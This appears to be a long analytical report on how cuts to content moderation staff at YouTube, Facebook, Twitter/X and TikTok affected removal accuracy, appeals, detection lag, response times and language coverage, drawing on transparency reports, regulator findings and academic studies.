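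YouTube may also have changed who appealed. It stopped issuing strikes, the penalties that count against a channel, for most videos it removed without human review. Uploaders with no strike to clear had less reason to appeal, and this may have discouraged people who knew they had broken a rule more than people who felt wronged. That would have raised the reinstatement rate somewhat even if the software had been as accurate as human reviewers. This effect probably doesn't explain a doubling, especially since YouTube said its software was sometimes less accurate than its reviewers.

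Comparisons with earlier years are also risky because Google revised its count of appeals in June 2020 to leave out complaints about other actions, such as age restrictions (Google, *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*, 2025).

To find the error rate, YouTube would have to sample removed videos, as Meta does to measure its precision. YouTube has published a different figure, prevalence, which is the share of views that go to videos that break its rules. *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* puts it at 0.16% to 0.18% for the last quarter of 2020. This figure doesn't measure the over-enforcement that YouTube had chosen to risk, because wrongly removed videos get no views.

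### Facebook removes less of some things and more of others

Facebook publishes counts of the posts it removes or otherwise restricts. In 2020, these counts rose for some rules and fell for others.

| Posts acted on | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-injury, Facebook | 1.7 million | 911,000 | 1.3 million |
| Suicide and self-injury, Instagram | 1.3 million | 275,000 | 1.3 million |
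| Child nudity and exploitation, Facebook | 8.6 million | 9.5 million | 12.4 million |
| Child nudity and exploitation, Instagram | About 1 million | 479,400 | 1.0 million |
| Graphic violence, Facebook | 25.4 million | 15.1 million | 19.2 million |
| Hate speech, Facebook | 9.6 million | 22.5 million | 22.1 million |

Rosen (2020), in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*, attributed the drop in removals of self-injury content on both apps, and of child exploitation content on Instagram, to the shortage of reviewers. Facebook relied heavily on people to judge this material. Their decisions also helped software find identical or near-identical copies, so one missed decision could leave many copies up. Rosen added that Facebook had still prioritized the most harmful posts, such as live videos. The number of removals may therefore have fallen more than users' protection did.

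Facebook's self-injury figures are weak evidence because the decline started too early. Facebook acted on 5.1 million self-injury posts in the last quarter of 2019, according to Silicon Republic's *Facebook claims hate speech amounts to around 0.1pc of content viewed*. The count fell by two-thirds in the next quarter, although the reviewers were at work for all but the last two weeks of it. Instagram's figures are more convincing because they fell by almost four-fifths when the reviewers left and returned to their old level in the following quarter.

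Even so, part of Instagram's fall came from mislabeling. According to Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* (2024), the company had acted on some self-injury posts under its rule on graphic violence and later moved them to the right category. It found the same mistake on Facebook after some manual review resumed in early September. Meta had still removed or restricted the mislabeled posts, so they don't count as under-enforcement.

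Meta did not say how many self-injury posts were counted as graphic violence, but they are unlikely to explain the whole fall in self-injury actions. Instagram's actions on graphic violence rose from 2.8 million to 3.1 million, while those on self-injury fell by a million. Even if all the extra 300,000 were self-injury posts, they would account for less than a third of the fall. Miscounted posts could account for more only if Instagram was catching less real graphic violence than before.

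More than 200 moderators gave a similar account in Foxglove's *Open letter from content moderators re* (2020). They wrote that managers had told them some material, such as graphic violence and child abuse, would no longer appear in their review tool. They said the "AI wasn't up to the job" because it removed important speech and left self-harm content up. The signatories were asking for hazard pay and the right to work from home, so they had a reason to stress how much Facebook needed them. But their account of self-harm content agrees with the company's own figures.

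Automation produced its clearest gain on hate speech. Facebook acted on more than twice as many posts as in the previous quarter, and software found 95% of them before users reported them, up from 89%. Rosen credited improved detection in English and wider automation in Spanish, Arabic, Indonesian and Burmese. Some of this work came before the lockdown, and the number of posts acted on had already risen from 5.5 million to 9.6 million in the previous quarter. The number also stayed high after many reviewers returned, as one would expect if the increase came from better software rather than a temporary decision to delete posts on weaker evidence.

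Human reviewers had not set a very high standard. In an experiment published before the lockdown, Caitlin Carlson of Seattle University and a colleague reported 300 posts that they believed broke Facebook's rules, and the company took down only about half, according to Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury*.

But a higher count doesn't prove that users saw less hate speech or that the additional removals were correct. Facebook first reported the prevalence of hate speech for the third quarter, at 0.10% to 0.11% of views, so there is no earlier figure for comparison. Hardly anyone could appeal, so the usual sign of wrongful removals was also missing.

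### The missing appeals and prevalence figures

Instagram recorded no appeals in the second quarter, and Facebook recorded very few. Users could still click to disagree with a decision, but Facebook did not promise to look at the post again. It left these clicks out of its appeal counts until 2022.

EFF, a digital rights group, compared the number of posts Instagram restored on appeal in the first two quarters of 2020. Among posts removed for child nudity and exploitation, Instagram restored 16,200 in the first quarter and 10 in the second. It had removed about half as many posts under this rule in the second quarter, so if the share of mistakes had stayed the same, users would have won back nearly 8,000. That is a rough estimate of how many people wrongly lost a post and had no way to get it back, and it excludes anyone who would never have appealed.

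Facebook did correct some errors without appeals. Its teams looked for patterns in the disagreement clicks and restored posts where they found a problem. On Facebook itself, the company restored 533,000 posts that it had removed as terrorist content, about 6% of the number it had acted on under that rule. Looking for patterns can catch a mistake that affects thousands of similar posts, such as a picture that software wrongly treats as banned, but is less likely to catch a mistake about one unusual post.

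In October 2020, a Brazilian user posted a picture with eight photographs of breast cancer symptoms as part of an annual awareness campaign. A classifier trained to recognize nudity removed it. Facebook's rules expressly allowed nudity for breast cancer awareness, and the picture had a Portuguese title giving its purpose, but the software did not recognize the words. A Portuguese-speaking reviewer would probably have seen within seconds that the post was allowed. The user appealed to Facebook and then to the Oversight Board, a body that Facebook set up to rule on disputed decisions. According to the Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, the company realized its mistake only when the Board took up the case. It restored the post in December, after the campaign had ended.

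Facebook also could not calculate prevalence, or how often users saw violating content, for graphic violence and adult nudity in the second quarter, because it had prioritized removing harmful posts over measuring them. That was a reasonable use of scarce reviewers, but it left the company without its main measure of under-enforcement for those rules just when its methods had changed most. Actions on graphic violence had fallen by 40%, and without a prevalence figure, nobody can tell whether users were posting less of it or Facebook was missing more.

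The charts in Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report August 2020* (2020) give the prevalence of self-injury content only as less than 0.05% of views. This figure is too coarse to help, because it would have stayed the same even if prevalence had tripled from 0.01% to 0.03%.

Measurement resumed in the third quarter of 2020. Facebook first estimated the prevalence of graphic violence for that quarter at 0.05% to 0.06%, then raised the estimate to about 0.07% in February 2021. The figure fell to 0.05% in the fourth quarter. In Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Q4 2021* (2021), which despite its title is the transcript of a call about the end of 2020, Rosen said that this and similar improvements came mainly from changes to how the company ranked posts in users' feeds. Because reviewers were also returning, the timing alone might have suggested that they were responsible.

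### The recovery in late 2020

YouTube started to bring more reviewers back in September. Its chief product officer, Neal Mohan, told the Financial Times that machines "couldn't be as precise as humans", Tubefilter reported. The company no longer wanted to accept so many wrongful removals in exchange for speed and coverage.

Facebook was already recovering in the third quarter. Rosen (2020), in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020*, reported that Instagram's actions on self-injury had risen back to 1.3 million and those on child nudity and exploitation to 1.0 million, even though review capacity was still below normal.

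Facebook could resume human review this quickly because it had kept its reviewers. The contractors had stayed on full pay and already knew the rules and tools, so most of them could start again as soon as Facebook had arranged for them to work from home. The employees who took over the most severe cases were also experienced, since their usual work included training and managing the contractors. If Facebook had dismissed everyone in March, it would first have had to recruit and train replacements during a pandemic.

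It is harder to tell how much of the rebound came from human reviewers. During the third quarter, Facebook also widened its rule on self-injury to cover more types of graphic posts, which would have raised the count with no change in staff. The child exploitation figures for those months included a burst of viral material that Facebook removed. Software changes alone can also raise these counts sharply. In the spring of 2021, Facebook's actions on self-injury rose from 5.1 million to 16.8 million in a single quarter. Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Second Quarter 2021* (2021) attributes increases that quarter to better detection in videos and to expanded matching, which let the company remove more old posts.

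The return to offices fits the staffing explanation better. Facebook brought some moderation teams back in early October 2020, and its actions on self-injury content rose to 2.5 million on Facebook and 3.4 million on Instagram that quarter. The company credited increased moderation, according to The Verge Today. The Facebook figure was still only half that of a year earlier.

The contractors bore much of the burden of this recovery. Facebook had said in April that returning would be voluntary, but according to the November letter, it forced moderators back and excused only those with a doctor's note about their own health. Michigan Public (2020) reported that in August the company had told its employees they could work from home until July 2021.

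As an emergency measure to save reviewers' time, Facebook had begun to close certain user reports and appeals automatically unless they looked high-risk. The Oversight Board found that these policies were still in force in May 2023, when Facebook automatically closed a user's appeal about an Instagram post that denied the Holocaust, without reviewing it. The post had been up since September 2020, and users had reported it six times. Automated systems handled four of those reports, either judging the post acceptable or closing the report. Human reviewers looked at the other two and also left the post up.

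## Speed: how long harm goes unnoticed and unanswered

Users had warned Facebook about the post that denied the Holocaust, but in other cases a company doesn't know about the harm. Detection lag is the time between a harm first appearing and the organization noticing it, while response time is the time between the organization receiving a report and acting on it. Losing the people who look for new problems will increase detection lag, and losing the people who work through reports will increase response time.

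### Finding a rare harm by chance

Suppose a new scam makes up one in every 10,000 posts, no user has reported it, and no classifier recognizes it. The company will notice the scam only if a reviewer happens to check one of those posts. If a share p of posts is harmful and reviewers check n posts at random, the chance that they see at least one harmful post is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each check catches the scam with probability p, all n checks miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. With 1,000 checks a day, the chance of catching it on any given day is 9.5%. The expected wait is one divided by that chance, or about 10.5 days.

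| Random checks a day | Chance of a hit each day | Expected wait | Chance of no hit in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.6 days | Almost zero |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 10.5 days | 5% |
| 100 | 1% | 100 days | 74% |

These figures assume that a reviewer who sees the scam will recognize it. If reviewers recognize it only half the time, the wait roughly doubles. Reviewers may also mistake the first example for an isolated case. If it takes ten examples before anyone sees a pattern, the company needs about 100,000 checks, which would take 10 days at the highest rate in the table and 1,000 days at the lowest.

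Companies can notice harm sooner by checking more of the posts that software flags, but that helps least with kinds of harm that are new to the software. They also rely on user reports, which work badly when nobody involved wants to complain. Meta said in 2023 that fewer than one in 10,000 posts viewed on its services showed child exploitation, a measure called prevalence. Alex Stamos of the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studies online abuse, objected to this use of prevalence in the Stanford Law School podcast *An Investigation into Self-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material Networks on Social Media*. Stamos considered prevalence a good measure for hate speech, where the aim is to keep it away from people who don't want to see it. But people who trade illegal images are looking for each other, and the harm doesn't depend on how many strangers come across the trade.

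Someone has to look for a trade like that to find it. After a tip from The Wall Street Journal, Stamos and two colleagues found a network of more than 500 accounts advertising such material, mainly on Instagram. Meta had thousands of people working on safety at the time, so a large staff does not guarantee that harm is noticed quickly. David Thiel, the Observatory's chief technologist, said Meta had built systems that handled known threats on a very large scale but had no team watching how this trade changed. When a platform blocked one search term, a version with one character changed could keep working for weeks.

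Stamos once supervised a child safety team at Facebook that did this sort of investigation, and he said everyone he knew from it had since left or been fired. He was defending the work of a team he used to manage, but the three researchers did find the network using only public data.

### How a small cut can cause a long queue

Detection lag grows roughly in proportion to the cut, so a tenth of the checks means about ten times the wait. Response time can grow much faster than that. In a simple queue, where reports arrive at random and a team handles them in order, the mean time from a report's arrival to a decision is

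mean time = 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals)

Capacity is the number of reports the team can handle in an hour, and arrivals are the number that come in. The formula treats the team as one very fast reviewer whose handling times also vary at random. With 90 reports arriving each hour, it gives these results:

| Capacity per hour | Mean time to a decision |
|---|---|
| 100 | 6 minutes |
| 95 | 12 minutes |
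| 91 | 1 hour |
| Below 90 | Backlog grows without limit |

A 5% cut in capacity doubles the time from report to decision, and a 9% cut multiplies it by ten. The team needs spare capacity because reports come in bursts, and reviewers who have nothing to do in a quiet spell can't save that time for the next burst. If capacity falls to 85 reports an hour while 90 arrive, the queue grows by five an hour. After a week, a new report joins behind 840 others and waits almost ten hours.

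In practice, losing reviewers delays urgent reports less, because reviewers don't take reports strictly in order. Suppose 10 of the 90 hourly reports are urgent, and reviewers interrupt other work to handle them. At a capacity of 91 reports an hour, urgent reports take 44 seconds on average, and the others take 67 minutes instead of an hour. At a capacity of 85, urgent reports still take only 48 seconds, while the backlog of ordinary ones keeps growing. A platform can therefore lose many reviewers without answering its most serious reports much later, as long as it can identify them before anyone reads them. If its ranking software misses a death threat because it is written in unfamiliar slang, that report will wait with the ordinary ones.

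Companies can also shorten a queue by closing reports unread, as Facebook began to do in 2020. That makes the average response time look better, because software can close a report almost instantly.

### Twitter's staff and response times after October 2022

The best public figures on response times before and after a cut come from Twitter, now X. In June 2023 eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, legally required the company to answer questions about hateful conduct between January 24, 2022 and May 31, 2023. Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, and eSafety's *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2024) gives the company's staff numbers just before the purchase and seven months later.

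| Staff worldwide | October 27, 2022 | May 31, 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trust and safety staff | 4,062 | 2,849 | −30% |
| Trust and safety engineers | 279 | 55 | −80% |
| Employed moderators | 107 | 51 | −52% |
| Contract moderators | 2,613 | 2,305 | −12% |
| Public policy staff | 68 | 15 | −78% |

X supplied these numbers, and eSafety found that several of X's answers were wrong or incomplete at the deadline. The categories are also hard to reconcile, because X counted 111 trust and safety staff in the Asia-Pacific region, including contractors, but 2,014 contract moderators there.

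The table shows that Twitter kept most of the moderators who read reports. The number of employed and contract moderators fell by 13%, from 2,720 to 2,356, while the number of safety engineers fell by 80%. In December 2022 Twitter also disbanded its Trust and Safety Council, a group of outside advisers, and had not replaced it by the time the company answered eSafety.

The median time to respond to a report of hateful conduct also rose, from 10 hours to 12 for tweets and from 16 hours to 28 for direct messages. Because 28 hours is the median, about half of the reports about direct messages took longer, although eSafety's *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff* describes the wait as up to 28 hours.

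The delay for tweets probably exposed few extra people to abuse, since most tweets get most of their views within ten hours. Delays matter more for direct messages, because a harasser can keep writing to one person all day. Twitter had no software that looked for hateful conduct in private messages, so it depended entirely on reports, and it identified only 18 hateful direct messages in the 16 months.

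It isn't clear how much of the slowdown came from the cuts, because the workload also grew. Twitter received about 865,000 reports of hateful conduct in Australia in the 277 days up to October 27, 2022, and about 830,000 in the next 216 days. Daily reports therefore rose 23%, from roughly 3,100 to 3,800. If reports rose as much elsewhere, the extra work may have contributed more to the slowdown than the 13% fall in the number of moderators.

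Twitter probably ranked these reports low, and reviewers got to them when they had time. It was probably not close to the point where the backlog grows without limit. Taken literally, the queue formula gives a mean wait of ten hours only if the team can handle one more report every ten hours than it receives, and no large team could keep its capacity that close to the volume of reports for months. Twitter had some reason to rank the reports low, since it judged that only 0.86% of the Australian reports described a real violation before the purchase and 0.75% afterwards. It also had no program for prioritizing hate speech reports from outside experts, which would presumably be right more often.

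X gave eSafety only one median response time for each period. Monthly figures would show whether responses slowed when the staff left, when banned users returned, or at some other time.

### The lapse in detecting known abuse images

Because the cuts eliminated many engineers but spared many moderators, they might be expected to damage detection more than response. A failure in the spring of 2023 fits that pattern.

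Large platforms use software called PhotoDNA to stop people from uploading child abuse images that the authorities already know about. It converts each picture into a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, and compares it with a list of known hashes from organizations such as the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). This works without a reviewer judging the picture, but somebody still has to notice if the software stops working.

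The Stanford researchers noticed known child sexual abuse images on Twitter before the company did. They had built a scanner that used the same method, partly so that students collecting posts on other subjects would never have to see such images. It sent any matches to NCMEC and kept no copies. According to Techdirt's *Research Shows Twitter Was Missing Known Child Sex Abuse Material* (2023), the scanner found more than 40 known images in about 100,000 tweets from March 12 to May 20, 2023. Catholic News Agency reported that Thiel called it "a surprise" to get any matches in such a small set.

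The finding doesn't give a rate for all of Twitter, because the researchers searched for particular terms while investigating this trade and so were far more likely to find such images than someone choosing tweets at random. Stamos thought there might have been hundreds or even tens of thousands of cases across the site, a range that mostly shows how little outsiders could know.

The researchers then had trouble reaching anyone at Twitter. In Stanford Law School's *MC Weekly Update 5/6*, Stamos said they tried to notify the company and heard nothing back. Renée DiResta, the third researcher, wrote that they had no trust and safety contacts left there and had to go through an intermediary. They eventually briefed the few remaining child safety staff, who fixed the fault after a while, apparently by May 20. Since nobody outside Twitter knows when the fault began, it may have lasted longer than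 the ten weeks the researchers covered.

Twitter had not noticed that its software was failing, and outsiders who did notice couldn't find anyone to tell. Having fewer staff could explain both delays. A count of moderators would not reveal either problem. A company loses its outside contacts when the employees who know them leave, even if it keeps every reviewer who reads ordinary reports.

Stamos, who had no inside knowledge of what went wrong, blamed the firing of engineers and investigators, and guessed that there was a warning light on a dashboard "that nobody was looking at". Stanford Internet Observatory's *Addressing the distribution of illicit sexual content by minors online* describes the lapse more cautiously as an "apparent and now resolved regression".

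One reason to doubt Stamos's explanation is that Twitter already had trouble detecting abuse. In April 2022, before the purchase, an internal team concluded that the company could not "accurately detect child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity at scale", according to a Verge article quoted in Slashdot's *How Twitter's Child Porn Problem Ruined Its Plans For an OnlyFans Competitor*. But that task is harder than the one that failed in 2023, because it includes finding new images as well as matching those already on a list. Software also breaks at companies with more staff. After the Stanford report, Meta found that a system for sorting reports of child abuse on Instagram had not been working properly.

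Even so, the lapse is better evidence about staffing than anything else from Twitter in this period. The company had not relaxed its rules on these images, and Musk had called removing them his top priority. The return of banned users might have increased uploads, but it would not explain why the software missed images that were on its list. The remaining explanation is a technical fault, which a company with only a fifth of its safety engineers left is likely to take longer to notice. An ordinary programming mistake could still have caused the fault, whatever the size of the team.

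X's own figures, reported in eSafety's *Second set of tech giants falling short in tackling child sexual exploitation*, also show a decline in detection. The share of child exploitation material that Twitter detected proactively fell from 90% to 75% in the three months after the purchase, so the share it learned of in other ways, such as user reports, rose from 10% to 25%. X said that its proactive detection improved again in 2023. That could be true even though the Stanford researchers were finding known images that spring, since a fault may affect only some uploads.

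X did not tell the Australian regulator eSafety how long it took to respond to reports of child exploitation. TikTok reported a median of 5 minutes for public posts, Twitch 8 minutes, and Discord 13 hours for direct messages. eSafety fined X A$610,500 for leaving this and other questions unanswered, and X challenged the decision in court.

Twitter also made it less likely that outsiders would catch the next fault. Soon after the repair, it cut off access to its data for the Stanford group and other academics. Researchers who wanted to keep the data they had already collected would have to pay at least $42,000 a month. Stamos said that without access he could not tell whether the fault was still fixed.

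### Hate speech before and after the takeover

Researchers have counted hate speech on Twitter more carefully than any other harm from this period. Most early studies covered only short periods. *X-posing Free Speech* (2024), for example, used tweets containing any of 32 slurs from one month before the takeover and one month after it. *Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots* (2023) followed users who had posted hateful tweets and measured how much hate they posted each day over a similar period. Their daily average nearly doubled, according to a university summary that eSafety quotes. This shows that people who already posted hate posted more of it, but not whether other users joined in or whether the increase lasted.

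The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, examined nine months of tweets in English. The average number of antisemitic tweets per week rose 106% after the purchase of Twitter, from 6,204 to 12,762.

*X under Musk's leadership* (Hickey, Fessler and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study, is the longest comparison. The researchers collected English posts containing slurs from a few randomly chosen five-minute periods each day between January 2022 and June 2023. Software then removed sexually explicit posts and those it did not rate as toxic. The researchers read 100 of the remaining posts and found 91 clearly hateful, compared with 44 of 100 before the filtering. They also collected posts containing common words such as "thing" to check whether posting had increased overall.

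| Weekly average | Before the purchase | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts | 2,179 | 3,246 | +50% |
| All posts in the comparison sample | 17.0 million | 18.4 million | +8% |
| Likes on hateful posts | 4,158 | 7,066 | +70% |

Adjusted for the growth in ordinary posts, the share of hateful posts rose by about 38%. The researchers checked whether one unusual week explained the result. Hateful posts jumped in April 2023, when conservatives boycotted Bud Light beer over an advertisement with a transgender celebrity. Without the worst week, the increase was still 44%.

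The study can't establish how much of this came from the staff cuts, and Hickey and colleagues don't claim that it does. The increase began shortly before Musk bought the company, while the old staff were still at work. Musk had promised lighter moderation, so some users may have started early because they expected to go unpunished. The American midterm elections followed in November.

Twitter then announced a general amnesty for banned users on November 25, 2022, and the press reported that it reinstated 62,000 accounts, 75 of which had more than a million followers. X told eSafety about 6,103 reinstated accounts, which the regulator took to be those in Australia. Twitter had suspended 194 of them for hateful conduct. X said it had assessed the risk of every account it reinstated, but it did not watch any of them more closely afterwards. Julie Inman Grant, who heads eSafety, called the combination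 of returning users and fewer safety staff "a bit of a perfect storm". It is hard to separate the effects of the returning users from those of the staff cuts.

In April 2023 the company also deleted the protections for transgender people from its hateful conduct policy. Posts with transphobic slurs rose by 260% over the study period, compared with 42% for racist slurs and about 30% for homophobic ones. A general shortage of reviewers would probably have affected the three groups more evenly. Politics and changing rules seem a likelier cause of the difference, though the deletion came too late to explain the whole rise.

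Slower responses can't explain much of the increase either. The number of hateful posts depends mainly on how many posts people write and how many the company eventually removes, and two more hours in the review queue changes neither. Staff cuts could still have contributed in other ways, for example if Twitter suspended fewer repeat offenders or stopped updating its classifiers. Nobody outside the company has the figures to check this.

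X disputes the conclusion that users saw more hate. Its policy is to leave up some posts that break its rules but show them to fewer people. In December 2022 Musk wrote that views of hate speech kept falling. X told eSafety that by July 2023 it had labeled more than 700,000 posts under its hateful conduct policy, and that labeled posts got 81% less reach. It also cited an analysis by the software company Sprinklr, which found that hateful tweets got 67% fewer views each than tweets that used slurs in a harmless way. The analysis compares two kinds of tweet after the purchase, so it doesn't show whether views of hate had gone up or down since the old staff left.

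X is right that counting posts does not measure views. Hickey and colleagues had no view counts from before the purchase, so they used likes instead. In the 2023 data, posts with more likes tended to have more views, though the correlation was only 0.61. Likes per hateful post should have fallen if X was hiding those posts effectively, but the average rose from 2.4 before the purchase to 2.7 after it. X did not immediately respond to The Independent's request for comment on the study.

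The 81% figure also applies only to posts that X found and labeled. If the number of hateful posts rose by half, X would have had to label about 41% of them to bring total views back to the old level, assuming each unlabeled post drew as many views as before. X told eSafety how many labels it applied but not what share of hateful posts received one.

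## Languages and local knowledge: cuts to outsourced moderation

The longest study of hate speech on Twitter covered only English posts, and X has far more moderators for English than for any other language. Moderators for smaller languages often work in tiny teams, many of them at outside firms. A cut that looks minor relative to a company's total staff can therefore leave it with no moderators who read a particular language.

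### How vendors organize review

A platform pays a vendor to staff a site, and the vendor recruits people there for each language or country the platform needs. One site may serve many countries, because big cities have residents from all over the world. Posts arrive at all hours, so moderators work in shifts. Keeping one reviewer on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week, which is more than four people can cover at 40 hours each, even before holidays and illness.

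According to X's *DSA Transparency Report*, moderators learn the job by taking classes, watching experienced colleagues and then handling real cases, with same-day coaching on their mistakes. Later, the vendor's quality auditors check their decisions, and moderators meet to discuss recent cases so that they interpret the rules the same way. In a small language team, the same few people may have to train newcomers and check each other's work, because an auditor who can't read a post has to trust a translation.

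If a platform ends or doesn't renew the contract for the site that handles a language, it loses the moderators, trainers and auditors for that language all at once. The work may move to another city, but most of these people won't move with it. Cutting one in ten moderators at every site instead would leave people who can still teach new colleagues.

Much of what outsourced moderators know is local. A word can be harmless slang in one country and an insult in another, as HIIG's *Inside content moderation* (2025) points out. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) describes a tweet that threatened Rwanda's president, called him a cockroach, and was still online five months later. Extremists used that word for Tutsi people during the 1994 genocide, so a reviewer who knows the history would recognize it as more than a personal insult.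 A vendor can list such words before it closes a site, but people keep inventing new nicknames and spellings, so someone has to keep updating the list.

### What the EU's staffing figures show

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to publish how many moderators they have for the EU's official languages. X's first count, in autumn 2023, was 2,294 people worldwide with skills in 11 EU languages, according to DFRLab's *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023). X reported a similar number to Australia's regulator for May 2023 (2,356), so the EU count reflects staffing after the first cuts under Elon Musk.

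Social Media Today found that X's next report listed 1,849 moderators, down 19%, and only seven EU languages. In May 2024 the European Commission demanded internal documents about the reduction, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels asks X for answers on content moderation* (2024). X's report for April to September 2024 listed 1,275 moderators, 44% below the first count. English was the primary language of 1,117 of them.

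The fall from 11 languages to seven may partly reflect a change in how X counted. The later report, which lists 1,275 moderators, gives seven primary languages, but a separate list of second languages adds Croatian, Greek, Irish, Latvian and Polish, with one speaker each, for a total of 12. If the 2023 list included second languages, X may have lost fewer than four languages. But Dutch is on neither of the later lists. In 2023, X had one Dutch-speaking moderator for 9 million users in the Netherlands, according to Daily Dot.

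X was also losing experience faster than the totals show. In the 2024 report, 422 moderators had been in their current role for less than a year, and about 900 for longer. So at least 60% of the people X counted in October 2023 had left or changed roles within about a year.

TikTok counts only moderators who work on EU content, so its totals can't be compared with X's. The first figure in the table comes from PTV News' *TikTok removed 4mn ‘violative’ videos in EU last month*, and the next two come from Kroet's *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight* (2024). The others come from Social Media Today or are calculated from the changes it reported.

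| Period | TikTok moderators for the EU | Source |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 6,125 | PTV News |
| October–December 2023 | 6,287 | Kroet |
| First half of 2024 | 6,354 | Kroet |
| Second half of 2024 | 5,807 | Social Media Today |
| First half of 2025 | About 4,500 | Social Media Today |
| Second half of 2025 | 3,674 | Social Media Today |
| First half of 2026 | 3,738 | Social Media Today |

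TikTok's EU audience grew from 136 million to 189 million over the same period, so the number of moderators per million users fell from about 45 to 20.

TikTok's total number of moderators rose slightly in early 2024, but the number of English, German and French moderators fell by 1,092. The group that reviews profiles and photos, which TikTok doesn't assign to any language, grew by 1,095. The two numbers are so close that TikTok may have moved people from one category to the other. Either way, the number of moderators assigned to a language fell by more than a sixth.

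A company can cut all its moderators for a small language without visibly changing its total number of moderators. In mid-2024 TikTok had ten moderators for Latvian, six for Estonian, and none for Maltese or Irish. Dismissing the whole Latvian team would have reduced its total number of EU moderators by 0.2%.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced a common template for these reports in July 2025. Part of the fall in TikTok's staffing figure in the second half of 2025 could therefore be due to a change in counting. TikTok's reported removals also quadrupled in that half-year, from about 28 million to 112 million, probably more because of a change in what it counted than in what users posted. The last two staffing figures follow the new template, so the small rise in 2026 is easier to interpret.

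### Moderators compared with the volume of posts

A language with few moderators may also have few posts. Manuel Tonneau and colleagues allowed for this in a 2025 study, *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms*. They took the DSA reports of six companies from summer 2023 to autumn 2024 and averaged the moderator counts for each language. To estimate the volume of content, they used a full day of Twitter posts, 375 million in all, and a random sample of about 26,000 YouTube videos. They then compared each language with English:

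relative allocation = (moderators ÷ posts in the language) ÷ (moderators ÷ posts in English)

On X, Portuguese had 9% as many moderators per post as English, and Arabic and Spanish each had 7%. The Media Leader's *Social platforms’ ‘language blind spots’ in content moderation bring brand safety concerns* reported that X had 27 moderators for every million daily posts in English. At 7% of that rate, Spanish had about two. Italian had roughly as many moderators as Bulgarian but 78 times as many posts. YouTube's staffing was more even, with more moderators per video for most EU languages than for English, although Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic averaged 55% of the English level.

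The study also estimated that 16 million X users in the EU, 14% of the total, had no moderator for their national language. The same was true of 8 million LinkedIn users and 7 million Snapchat users.

These figures show how thinly X had staffed some languages, but not how many moderators each language needed. Harmful posts may be more common in one language than another, and X may not have had enough moderators even for English. The Twitter posts also date from September 2022, at least a year before the staff counts. The counts also depend on how X classifies its staff. In 2024 it listed 15 moderators with Spanish as a primary language and 41 with Spanish as a second language.

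Tonneau and colleagues (2026) estimated what this staffing could achieve. They assumed that 31% of X's moderators worked on hate speech, that each checked 100 tweets an hour for eight hours, and that three people checked every tweet. On those assumptions, the 20 Spanish-speaking moderators X had in 2023 could check about 1,650 of the roughly 12 million tweets posted in Spanish each day. Software ranked the tweets so that moderators saw the most suspicious and popular ones first. Even so, the simulated moderators prevented an average of only 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets across six languages. They prevented some of it in English, French and German, but almost none in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese.

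The same study gives a reason to doubt that cutting moderators made a large difference. Tonneau and colleagues tracked tweets posted about a month before Musk bought Twitter, when its old team was still in place. Five months later, only 20.4% of the hateful tweets were gone, hardly more than the share of other tweets. They found no detectable difference between languages, though the sample was too small to reveal modest ones. But if Twitter was already removing little hate speech in any language, later cuts could not have reduced users' protection by much.

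### TikTok's closures in Europe

In April 2024, TikTok (2024) wrote that people were still important for "more nuanced and complex rules such as harmful misinformation". That September, it dismissed its entire Dutch team of 300 moderators, according to *Lay-off of TikTok's entire content moderation team in the Netherlands* (Van Sparrentak, 2024). These dismissals could account for over half of the fall in the number of TikTok moderators in the EU in that half-year.

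Van Sparrentak, a member of the European Parliament, asked whether TikTok could meet its legal duties without local staff who spoke the language. Virkkunen replied that the DSA sets no specific rules on moderation resources but does require diligent enforcement and qualified staff to oversee complaints (*Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on behalf of the European Commission*, 2025). A company can therefore legally close a national team if it can still do the work another way.

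In 2025 TikTok moved to close a trust and safety team of about 150 people in Berlin. The staff went on strike that July, and their union, ver.di, objected that software and outside contractors would take over the work. In August TikTok put hundreds of moderation jobs in London at risk and said some of the work would move to other European offices and to contractors. Replacing employees with contractors could preserve the number of moderators who read a language but lose the most experienced ones.

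The chair of the House of Commons science and technology committee asked TikTok for evidence that the London cuts would not put users at risk. Some of the moderators took legal action, alleging that TikTok had dismissed them to stop them from unionizing. TikTok rejected the claim and described the cuts as part of a wider reorganization. The dispute is about TikTok's motive, so a ruling would not show whether moderation got worse.

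TikTok's main defense was that software already did most of the moderation. In August 2025, it said automation handled over 85% of removals. The share was 93.8% in the second half of 2025, Social Media Today reported, and 94.1% in the first half of 2026. But this share can rise just because moderators find fewer harmful videos. Suppose software finds 49 and moderators find 51. If the company cuts moderators until they find only five, the automated share rises from 49% to 91% even though the software hasn't improved.

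That is probably only part of the explanation at TikTok. The automated share for posts about mental and behavioral health rose from 49% in 2023 to 90% in 2025, while TikTok was removing more harmful content overall. As its staff shrank, TikTok also got faster at responding to a small number of high-priority requests. The company said in *Digital Services Act* (2025) that it had halved its median response time to government orders, from six hours to three. It had also cut 20 hours from its response time to trusted flaggers, expert organizations whose reports get priority under EU law.

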